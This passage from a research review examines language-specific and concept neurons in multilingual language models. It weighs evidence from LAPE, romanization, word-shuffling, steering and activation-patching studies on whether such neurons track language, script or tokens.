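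Studies of newer models mostly find language neurons concentrated only in the later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE, the method Tang and colleagues had used, to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Aya-Expanse models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most of the neurons are in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks near the beginning. The distribution-aware study's counts for the same model are also skewed toward later layers, although the study describes its layer pattern as U-shaped. Of the 4,587 neurons selected by LAPE, 420 (9%) are in the first half of the network. Of the 2,972 single-language neurons selected by the study's new method, 219 (7%) are in the first half, and 91 of those are in one layer.

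Armstrong and colleagues found the Spanish and Chinese neurons concentrated in the final layers of all three of their models, while the English and code neurons were spread evenly. They suggest that instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example requests and answers, moves language-specific processing out of the early layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo show the late-layer concentration as base models, before any instruction tuning.

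Gurgurov and colleagues point instead to differences in architecture or in the mix of training data. The data explanation fits the known cases fairly well. The six languages other than English in Tang and colleagues' study made up about 0.6% of LLaMA-2's training text. By comparison, about 5% of Llama 3.1's training text was not English, and two thirds of BLOOM's was not. But these models differ in many other ways, and none of the studies compared two models that differ only in training data.

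### Language identity in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found language-specific features throughout Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. This suggests that the middle layers hold information about language even though they have few language-specific neurons.

Researchers took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors of each sentence in every layer. They then computed each language's average position, or centroid. In the first, eighth and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences lay closest to the centroid of their own language. If a middle layer encoded only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would lie about equally far from each centroid. The clusters overlapped slightly more in the eighth layer than in the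 last.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from these sentence vectors, with 5,000 sentences per language. They scored it with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each language, then averages across languages. Its maximum is 1. The score was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.91 in every other layer.

Martins and Dunn also collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish when it reads them, but the distances support this only modestly. The share of these sentences closest to the Spanish centroid rose from 15% in the first layer to 32% in the last, but the other 68% in the last layer were closest to French, even though none of them are valid French.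 In that layer, 97% of the comparison sentences with a clearly Portuguese context were also closest to French. The nearest centroid in the last layer therefore seems to be a poor guide to the language of such short texts.

Martins and Dunn's main result contradicts the idea that the middle layers are free of language information, but it is compatible with the neuron counts. The counts include only units that respond selectively to a language, while the classifier measures what is in the whole residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Portuguese and French sentences start with different tokens, so their vectors differ from the start. That difference carries forward, even through layers with no language-specific neurons, unless a layer cancels it.

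The classifier can also combine many weak signals, none of which would pass a selectivity cut-off. In the subject experiment of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, decodability was high even though no single neuron was strongly selective.

The result is also consistent with the high similarity between translations that Tang and colleagues measured in the middle layers. Two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ by a small, consistent offset. If every French sentence has the same offset from its Spanish translation, and sentences otherwise vary little along the direction of that offset, a classifier can easily separate the languages.

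Counts of language-specific neurons rise in the final layers, but the classifier's score doesn't. This fits the view that these late neurons help choose words in the right language, using information already in the vector. The result doesn't establish that view, since Martins and Dunn studied one small model and didn't test whether it uses the information their classifier found.

### Neurons that several languages share

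Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B overlapped. They suggested this was because the two languages share characters, an explanation the next section examines. They also noticed that neurons in larger models tended to be tied to a single language.

The distribution-aware method separates neurons that set one language apart from neurons that set a group apart. The results for Llama-3.1-8B differ greatly between languages:

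| Language | Single-language neurons | Neurons shared with other languages | Shared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |

Chinese has hardly any neurons of its own, and it shares 232 of its 403 neurons with Japanese alone. French and Spanish are closely related, but only 129 neurons belong to just those two languages, about 13% of the French total and 15% of the Spanish. Chinese also shares most of its neurons with other languages in two other models, 88.1% in SmolLM3-3B and 83.4% in Qwen3-4B. The shared portion of English neurons varies more between models. It rises to 64.1% in Qwen3-4B, which was trained heavily on English and Chinese, and where English most often shares neurons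 with Chinese.

Some methods make sharing look rarer than it is. Kojima and colleagues reported that any two of their six languages shared less than 5% of their neurons. In one model, French and Chinese shared 93 of 2,000, while Chinese and Japanese shared 27. But when their method looks for one language's neurons, it treats texts in the other five as counterexamples. If a neuron responds equally to Chinese and Japanese, about half of the texts that activate it most are Japanese, so its average precision for Chinese is only around 0.5 and it is unlikely to be selected for either language. Armstrong and colleagues found Jaccard overlaps below 0.003 between their four sets, but each neuron's shares across languages must add up to 1, so a high share for one language leaves less for the rest. Their sample also contained no closely related languages.

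Gurgurov and colleagues used LAPE, which can assign a neuron to several languages, and found clear patterns by language family. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250, or 76.5% of the Dutch neurons and 59.0% of the Afrikaans neurons. The neurons for Germanic languages were also distributed similarly across the layers.

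The same study reports that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons tied to them and share few of these with languages in Latin script. Tibetan had 1,492, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, against 298 for Spanish and 284 for German. One exception is Maltese, which uses Latin letters but had 617, more than Korean, Arabic or Russian. Tibetan and Maltese probably both had little training text, which could partly explain their high counts.

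Sentences that mix languages are a harder case because each belongs to two languages at once. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) took French and Chinese sentences and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words with translations into English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean. Using the method of Kojima and colleagues, they found that the neurons in Aya-23-8B most selective for each mixture were mainly in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp peak in the last layer.

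Trinley and colleagues conclude that the base language shapes the activity more than the language of the inserted words. In a separate comparison, they took the neurons that supplied 90% of the activity on each mixture and left out those that all languages shared. The remaining neurons overlapped more among mixtures based on French than among mixtures based on Chinese. The difference was significant in 28 of 32 layers in Aya-23-8B and in 31 of 32 in a Llama model adapted to Chinese, but the average gap in Jaccard overlap was only about 0.005. French also shares its alphabet with three of the five inserted languages, so the gap may reflect script or relatedness rather than the role of the base language. The sentences were also artificial, because word-by-word replacement ignores grammar, and the results may not carry over to the way bilingual people mix languages.

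### Why English has so few

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, about a sixth as many as Vietnamese, which has the second fewest. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer such neurons for it. To support this, they shifted the sentence vectors of every language towards one target language and measured how closely translations matched. In LLaMA-2 70B, the match was best when the target was English. If the shared representation in the middle layers already resembles English, English text needs less conversion into and out of it.

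BLOOM offers a partial check of this explanation, because English made up about a third of its training data rather than 90%. English still had the fewest neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version, but the gap nearly closed, as the explanation predicts, with 445 for English and 551 for Vietnamese. Training share doesn't account for the other differences, though. Vietnamese made up 3% of BLOOM's data but had fewer neurons than Indonesian, which made up 1.4% and had 2,823.

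Another interpretation is that LAPE misses English neurons. A neuron that is active on most tokens in six languages but never on English distinguishes English perfectly. LAPE rejects it because its entropy is $\ln 6$, or 1.79, close to the maximum of $\ln 7$, or 1.95. The distribution-aware method can find such neurons. It raised the number of English neurons identified in Llama-3.1-8B from 61 to 188, and most of these had negative average gate values on English text.

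The correction explains only part of the anomaly. Even with shared neurons included, English has the lowest total of the seven languages in all three models the study gives counts for. In Llama-3.1-8B, English has 264 neurons, compared with 347 for Vietnamese and 999 for Indonesian. The negative gate values are also consistent with English being the model's default, since a network could mark departures from English instead of marking English itself.

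Alternatively, English may rely on many neurons that other languages also use. Those neurons would be active in every language, so they would not count as specific to English, however much English depended on them. Armstrong and colleagues lean towards this explanation and describe English ability as distributed throughout the network. Counts of selective neurons cannot distinguish a language that needs few neurons from one that shares most of its neurons with other languages, so settling the question requires experiments that silence neurons.

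## Script, tokenization and token frequency as rival explanations

A neuron that is much more active on Hindi than on English, French and Spanish may be responding to the Devanagari script, the particular tokens, the number of tokens per word, or how common those tokens were in training, rather than to Hindi as a language. Hindi text differs from text in the other three languages in all these ways, so LAPE and the other methods that compare activity will label the neuron language-specific whichever difference it responds to.

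### Five neurons that look alike

The table shows five imaginary neurons in a model that had little Hindi in its training data. In a sample of Hindi, English, French and Spanish, all five would be active mainly on Hindi. Marathi is a different language written in the same script as Hindi. Tibetan has its own script and also made up little of the training data.

| What the neuron responds to | Hindi | Marathi | Hindi in plain Latin letters | Tibetan | English with many unusual names |
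|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in any form | active | – | active | – | – |
| Devanagari letters | active | active | – | – | – |
| A few very common Hindi tokens | active | – | – | – | – |
| Tokens that continue a word | active | active | active | active | active |
| Tokens that were rare in training | active | active | – | active | – |

Rewriting Hindi in Latin letters stops three of these neurons from activating, each for a different reason, so this test alone cannot show which property a neuron responds to.

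The fourth neuron depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits words in each language. *MoTo* (2026) uses the term fertility for the number of tokens in a given text. When one language dominates the text used to build a tokenizer, its words fill the vocabulary, and words in other languages break into more pieces. Suppose a tokenizer cuts a typical Hindi word into six tokens. A neuron active on every token of a word except the first would be active on 83% of Hindi tokens. If only one English token in five continues a word, the neuron would be active on 20% of English tokens, and LAPE could label it a Hindi neuron.

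Token frequency could explain some high neuron counts that script cannot. Gurgurov and colleagues found many neurons for Maltese, which uses Latin letters, and some of them may respond to any token that was rare in training.

The clearest evidence that LAPE can mislead in this way comes from ParsBERT, a monolingual Persian model. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to it and found the most language-specific neurons for Japanese in almost every layer, with few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. Training on Persian is unlikely to produce neurons for Japanese. A more likely explanation is that Japanese characters are unlike anything else in the sample, whereas the other four languages share the Latin alphabet. A neuron that responds to Latin letters is active on all four, so LAPE does not count it as language-specific.

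Other neurons with a language label may detect particular tokens. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ranks neurons by how well they separate prompts in one language from the rest. One neuron with a perfect score for Arabic responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes, mostly in religious or formal text. Another, which scores 0.917, activates after certain Arabic tokens. The study found no single neuron that controls the output language.

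### The same sentences in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the script explanation directly in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They studied neurons and SAE features in two Llama models, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Their text came from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. The eleven languages included Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with English and Spanish for comparison.

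They used a standard transliteration program to rewrite the non-Latin languages in Latin letters. One version kept diacritics, the marks above and below letters that show exact sounds, and the other removed them to leave plain ASCII characters. They ran LAPE separately on the native text and on each romanized version, and compared the lists of neurons.

The Jaccard overlap between the native and romanized lists was typically below 0.3, whereas the lists should have been nearly the same if the neurons responded to the language itself. Overlap was higher for Spanish because romanization barely changes it. Even the two romanized versions of Hindi activated largely different neurons. The overlap between the romanized lists and the English list was near zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between native and romanized neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then fell, while for SAE features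 it stayed low in every layer.

Verma and colleagues describe the neuron lists as nearly disjoint, but Jaccard overlap is lower than the share of each list that also appears in the other. If two lists are equally long, a Jaccard overlap of 0.3 means that 46% of each list also appears in the other. The average overlap was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, so roughly 20% and 40% of each list was shared. Two random lists, each containing 1% of a model's neurons, would share only about 1%. Script therefore has a large effect on which neurons LAPE selects, but a substantial minority are still selected when the script changes, and this share is higher in the larger model.

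### Shuffled words

As a control, the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, which keeps the script, vocabulary and token frequencies but destroys the grammar. The lists changed much less, with an average overlap of about 0.60 that often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script. SAE features for several Latin-script languages were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests that some of these features respond to sequences of words.

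The result for Korean and the Cyrillic languages is the most informative, because Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and a program that shuffles text at the spaces would leave most of their sentences intact. The control also cannot distinguish responses to letters from responses to vocabulary, since neurons that respond to Devanagari letters and neurons that respond to common Hindi words will both still respond to shuffled text. The control does make grammar an unlikely explanation for most language-specific neurons.

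### Why romanization is an imperfect test

Romanizing a text changes its script, but it also replaces every token, alters the number of tokens per word, and produces text that is rare in the model's training data, especially if it includes diacritics, which people seldom type. A neuron could therefore drop off the list because it responds to particular tokens or to familiar text rather than to the script.

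Verma and colleagues tried to rule out unfamiliarity by asking the models to translate native and romanized sentences into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a translation with a reference:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
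| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They conclude that the larger models understand romanized text but still process it with different neurons. The scores support this for Russian and, to a lesser extent, Bulgarian, but the models understood romanized Japanese and Urdu poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model used for most of the detailed results, the score for Hindi fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the text was romanized. So for most of the languages, the neurons may not overlap simply because the model cannot read the romanized text.

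Another problem is that the researchers ran LAPE afresh on each version, so the comparison languages changed script along with Hindi. A neuron that is equally active on Hindi in both scripts could still drop off the list because romanized Urdu, which closely resembles romanized Hindi, now activates it too, or because the cut-off for the lowest 1% has moved. Measuring how often the neurons selected on native-script Hindi activate on romanized Hindi would avoid this.

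### What the surviving neurons do

Verma and colleagues also asked whether the neurons on both the native and romanized lists carry more abstract information about language. They used lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, grammar and sound system. They tried to predict these properties from each neuron's average activation in each language, and tested the predictions on languages left out of the fit. Neurons on both lists gave the best predictions, better than those on only one. Information about language families was available from the early layers, and information about sound systems mainly in the last ones. Neurons that survived word shuffling had no such advantage.

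These scores should be read with some caution because each prediction rests on one data point per language, and the researchers kept the best score within each group of properties, which favours chance matches.

In their last experiment, they silenced the neurons that LAPE had selected on both normal and shuffled text. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.06 times when they silenced an equal number of random neurons. Silencing neurons selected only on normal text had little effect. Some of the damaged outputs mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within a single word.

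For the romanization lists, they replaced each neuron's activation on Hindi text with its average on English text, and vice versa. This time, replacing the neurons shared by both lists changed perplexity by only about 5% in the Llama models. Replacing the neurons selected only on native script had much larger effects. In Llama-3-8B, it made Hindi perplexity 7.7 times as high. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi perplexity fell to 0.31 times the original, but only because the model had switched to fluent English.

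The study's main conclusion is that text generation depends most on units that surface changes do not affect. The shuffling experiment supports this, but the romanization experiment is evidence against it, a conflict noted in the study's appendix. The two results are easier to reconcile if the important neurons respond to letters and tokens, which shuffling preserves and romanization does not.

The size of the effects is uncertain. The reported changes imply that Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,300 on English before any intervention, far higher than a working model normally has on ordinary English. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anything from 0.15 to 3.15, so the control was unstable.

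### Romanized words inside the model

Other experiments suggest that a model handles the two scripts of a language in similar ways. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to the vector in an earlier layer to see which token it would produce. When Llama-2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, fragments of the romanized Hindi word *darwaza* appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari form. They call this latent romanization.

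In the last ten layers of Gemma-2 9B, the logit lens sometimes assigned romanized tokens a probability above 0.1 for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. This happened in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and up to about 20% for the last. The logit lens shows that a vector resembles a romanized token, but this doesn't establish that the model needs to pass through that form.

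A separate experiment tested whether meaning carries over between scripts. The researchers took the vectors for a word such as "elephant" from a prompt that translated it from Hindi, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word into Italian. At many layers, the model produced the Italian word for "elephant". The probabilities were almost identical whether the Hindi source was in Devanagari or in Latin letters.

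This is consistent with the low overlap that Verma and colleagues found. LAPE excludes any neuron that is active in all languages, so neurons that carry a meaning shared across languages are mostly absent from both of their lists. Also, one study used single common words with informal romanization, while the other used whole sentences with formal romanization.

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts with the romanized forms that people actually use. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could distinguish the two scripts almost perfectly in later layers but barely better than chance in the earliest ones, which is surprising because the two versions start from different tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of just five attention heads with the outputs those heads produced on a native-script prompt. When they did this throughout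 generation, the output switched from romanized Hindi to Devanagari in every test. The same heads often worked for other languages.

Script choice in this model is therefore partly separate from language choice, and it depends in part on attention. Studies that examine only feed-forward neurons will miss attention's role. *The Latin Substrate* leaves open whether language-specific neurons supply the signals that these heads use.

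### Separate tokens as the cause

Armstrong and colleagues argue that neurons specialise because parts of the training data use different tokens. If so, language-specific neurons are a by-product of differences in vocabulary, and neurons should specialise less when two languages share many tokens than when they share none.

Their data offer little support for this prediction. English and Spanish share an alphabet and many word fragments, yet the Jaccard overlap between their neurons was at most 0.0004 in any of the three models. The highest overlap, 0.0029, was between Spanish and Chinese. These values are all tiny, partly because the selection rule discourages overlap, so they are weak evidence either way. A proper test would vary the tokens and hold everything else constant.

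Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with two copies of English. They doubled a model's vocabulary so that every token had a twin with a different number. Texts in "English 1" used the original tokens and texts in "English 2" used the twins, cut at exactly the same places. To trace what the model learned, they added 2,048 invented facts to the training data, some more often in one copy than in the other. They then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in language $A$ to the number of times a fact had appeared in each language:

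$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B, \qquad \text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

The score is 100% if reading a fact in language $B$ helps as much as reading it in $A$, and 0% if it doesn't help at all. For the two copies of English it was −2.6%, effectively zero, and −1.5% in a model with 7 billion parameters. The score rose to 8.6% when each pair of twin tokens shared 20% of their embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input), and to 82.7% when they shared 50%.

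Separate tokens alone can therefore keep a model's knowledge of two languages apart, even when the languages are identical. Gaber and colleagues measured knowledge and did not look for neurons, but their model would be a good place to test Armstrong and colleagues' explanation. If LAPE found "English 2 neurons" there, those neurons could not be responding to anything linguistic.

For real languages, differences in tokens explain only part of the gap. An ordinary model trained on English and Arabic scored 0.9%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, so that both languages used the same tokens, raised the score to at most 12.6%. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because of grammar or because word-by-word translation ignores context.

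*False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports a related experiment that also controlled for token frequency and for how well the tokenizer split words. Bilingual models with more shared tokens represented their two languages more similarly and transferred more skill between them. Shared tokens helped most when they had the same meaning in both languages, but they helped even when their meanings differed.

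### One language in two scripts, several in one

Serbian offers a cleaner comparison than romanized Hindi. Its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters in everyday life, and converting between them does not change the words. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features that 30 Serbian sentences activated in each script, using Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The sentences had nearly the same number of tokens in both scripts, and the small differences in length did not predict how similar the features were.

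| Sentences compared | Average Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. Overlap between the two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell. Karne read the features from the last token only. If that token is a full stop, it is the same in both scripts, which could raise all the overlaps. The gap between matching and unrelated sentences is therefore better evidence than the 0.58 alone.

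Karne counted every active feature, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only those selective for a language. Both results could be right if changing the script leaves most of the representation intact but replaces the small part that marks the language. Serbian may also be an easy case, because training data probably contains far more Serbian in each of its scripts than romanized Hindi.

Studies that keep the script constant show that script can't explain everything. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to varieties of Arabic in two Arabic models, ALLaM and Fanar. Neurons for the spoken dialects of cities such as Cairo, Rabat and Beirut had an overlap of 0.40 with one another in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, but only 0.09 and 0.14 with neurons for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. All of these varieties use Arabic script, so the neurons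 must respond to something else, possibly formality or common words rather than the dialect itself.

Martins and Dunn's classifier, which used all the information in a sentence vector, shows both effects. Thai, the only language in the data with Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer. Hindi scored 0.74 to 0.77, the lowest of the model's officially supported languages, because the classifier confused it with other languages in Devanagari. But Spanish and Portuguese, which share an alphabet, scored 0.93 to 0.97. The three clusters of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences also appeared in transcripts of TED talks, so they do not depend on the formal style of parliamentary proceedings.

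Tang and colleagues suggested that Chinese and Japanese share neurons because they share characters. The languages are unrelated, so common ancestry is unlikely to explain the overlap, but borrowed vocabulary might, since Japanese took many words from Chinese. Korean and Vietnamese also borrowed heavily from Chinese, but now write those words in other scripts. If Chinese shares far more neurons with Japanese than with Korean or Vietnamese, shared characters are the better explanation. Hindi and Urdu allow the opposite comparison because they are very similar in speech but use different scripts, although their formal vocabularies differ.

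### Controls for a sound claim

To claim that a neuron responds to a language, researchers would need to rule out the alternatives with several kinds of text:

- Parallel text, in which every language has the same sentences, keeps topic and style constant.
- Matched token counts remove differences in how finely the tokenizer cuts words. Where matching is impossible, researchers can count a neuron as active once per word instead of once per token. They should also compare tokens that were similarly common in training.
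- A second script for the same language shows whether the neuron depends on the letters. The model must understand the second script well, as a translation test can confirm, and the list of neurons must stay fixed.
- Other languages in the same script show whether the neuron responds to the script in general. Close relatives are the hardest test, because they also share many tokens.
- A separate collection of text in another register, such as conversation instead of news, shows whether the neuron generalises beyond the sample that selected it.

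Serbian could supply most of these at once. If a neuron is active on Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script, but not on Russian or Bulgarian (Cyrillic) or Polish (Latin), its activity would be hard to explain by script. Testing the neuron on Croatian, which uses Latin script and is easily understood by Serbian speakers, would then show whether it responds to Serbian alone or to the wider language the two share.

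## Neurons that respond to the same meaning in several languages

LAPE and similar rules discard any neuron that is about equally active in every language, so they cannot find one that responds to "earthquake" in Spanish, Chinese and English. To find these neurons, researchers compare neuron activity on sentences about a concept with activity on other sentences in the same language, repeat this in other languages, and check whether the same neurons turn up each time.

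Shared neurons are consistent with the layered account that Tang and colleagues proposed, in which the early layers map text into a common space and the last layers map the result into words of the output language. Zhao and colleagues proposed a version in which the middle layers work in English. Much of the evidence for the layered account comes from whole residual-stream vectors, so it reveals little about which neurons do the mapping.

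### Concept neurons during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for concept neurons in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model with public snapshots from several stages of training. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", "joy" and "kitchen". For each one, they took 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't, then machine-translated the sentences into other languages.

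For each neuron, they scored every sentence by the neuron's highest output on any of its tokens, ranked the sentences by that score, and computed the average precision, the measure that Kojima and colleagues used for languages. With 100 earthquake sentences and 1,000 others, a perfect neuron scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.09. A neuron that responds to Spanish in general has no advantage on this test because all the sentences in a ranking are in the same language.

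For each concept and language, Riemenschneider and Frank kept the 500 neurons with the highest scores. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the lists for one concept in two languages, the overlap is

$$O = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{500}$$

In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons, or roughly 83. The model has 98,304 neurons (24 layers of 4,096), so two random lists of 500 would share only two or three, or about 0.5%. The observed overlap is more than 30 times as high.

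Random lists are a lenient baseline because the sentences in each language are translations of the same originals. Names and numbers often stay the same in translation, and long sentences usually stay long. A neuron that responds to a place name in several earthquake sentences could therefore appear on the "earthquake" list in every language without responding to earthquakes. A stricter baseline would compare the Spanish list for "earthquake" with the French list for "joy", since neurons that respond to general properties of sentences could appear on both.

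The changes during training are harder to explain this way, because the sentences were the same at every stage. Overlap was low at step 1,000 and much higher by the end of training. Most of the alignment between languages had developed by step 100,000 of 400,000. In the trained model, the early layers contained many concept neurons, but the languages shared few of them. Sharing was highest in layers 10 to 17. The layered picture predicts this if early-layer neurons respond to particular words and middle-layer neurons respond to meanings.

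Neurons also aligned more closely among some languages than others. Languages written in Latin letters were more similar to one another than to the rest, and pairs that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi, formed small clusters. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts, were also close, so script alone cannot explain the pattern.

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the trend to compression. A model with limited capacity saves space by storing one representation of "earthquake" instead of dozens. They found further support by training a classifier to identify the language from a single token's vector. The classifier was accurate in every layer of the model at training step 1,000, but by the end of the model's training its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dipped in the middle layers. Martins and Dunn found no such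 dip in Llama 3.2 1B, but they averaged over whole sentences, which leaves much more evidence of the language in each vector.

### Spanish neurons, English text

Riemenschneider and Frank also steered the model by setting the top 500 neurons they had found for a Spanish concept to their typical values on that concept and letting the model write from an empty prompt. With the neurons for earthquakes, the model at step 10,000 wrote mostly Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English.

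The early neurons thus encoded both a concept and a language, while the later ones encoded mainly the concept. The switch to English is weaker evidence that the model represents concepts in English, because English was the most common language in BLOOM's training data and a model with no instruction about language would probably default to it anyway. Neurons selected on Swahili sentences did not lead to much Swahili text at any stage.

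### Transfer neurons

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for the neurons that move a text into and out of the common space. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, each with 32 layers, using sentences in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian with English translations.

For each layer, they averaged the final-token vectors of many Japanese sentences to get a Japanese centroid. The average of the Japanese sentences and their English translations served as the centroid of the common space. A neuron's score is the amount by which its output moves a sentence towards one of these centroids:

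$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(u_k + a_k w_{out},\, C) - \cos(u_k,\, C)\Big]$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward block, $a_k$ is the neuron's activation (the product of gate value and second value), $w_{out}$ is its output weights, and $C$ is the centroid. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for inbound neurons, which move sentences towards the common space, and layers 21 to 32 for outbound neurons, which move them towards a particular language. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring of each kind, about 0.2% of the model's neurons.

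To test the inbound neurons, Tezuka and Inoue set the neurons' activations to zero on new sentences. Normally, the vectors of a Japanese sentence and its English translation are more similar in the middle layers than those of two unrelated sentences. Silencing the neurons removed most of this difference, while silencing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. For Dutch and Italian, some of the difference remained, which they attribute to the two languages being close to English from the start.

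The researchers also measured the effect on factual questions that Llama 3 8B had originally answered fairly well. The scores are token F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one:

| Language | Original score | Change without inbound neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
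| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that inbound neurons are essential for answering, but the pattern across languages does not fit their explanation well. If the loss came from failing to reach the common space, Japanese and Korean should show the largest losses, because they start farthest from English. But the largest losses were in the two languages that needed the least transfer.

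Many inbound neurons may do general work. Their activity was mostly unrelated to the input language, and the Dutch and Italian lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.75. The scoring rule also favours neurons that add large vectors, while random neurons usually add small ones, so random neurons are a weak control. Random neurons with similarly large outputs would be better. Silencing the same inbound neurons while the model answers English questions would also help show whether they do general work, since English should need little or no transfer.

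The outbound neurons are easier to interpret. Most are in the final layer, and their activity is more closely tied to the input language, especially among the highest-scoring ones. Many are probably the same late language-specific neurons that LAPE and similar methods find. Tezuka and Inoue's work therefore suggests that those neurons move a sentence's vector towards the region for the output language.

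### Copying a concept between translations

Activation patching is a more direct test for a common space. Researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's vector from the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

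After copying in the first dozen layers, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying at about layers 12 to 16 made it produce the Italian word for "lemon", and copying at later layers made it produce the Italian word for "book". The vector at the end of the prompt therefore held the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

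In a further experiment, the researchers took the vectors for "book" from five prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and replaced the vectors of the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt with their average. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the vectors came from a single prompt. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. If the model kept a separate representation of "book" for each language, averaging across languages should have blurred the meaning.

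The result held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23-8B. It is the best causal evidence that models use concept representations that several languages share. But the experiment covers only simple words, and because the researchers intervened on whole vectors, it doesn't show how many neurons represent a concept.

### English, then content, then the target language

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find when the output language and the content of a whole sentence become available. They worked mainly with gemma-3-4b-pt, a Google model with 34 layers and no instruction tuning.

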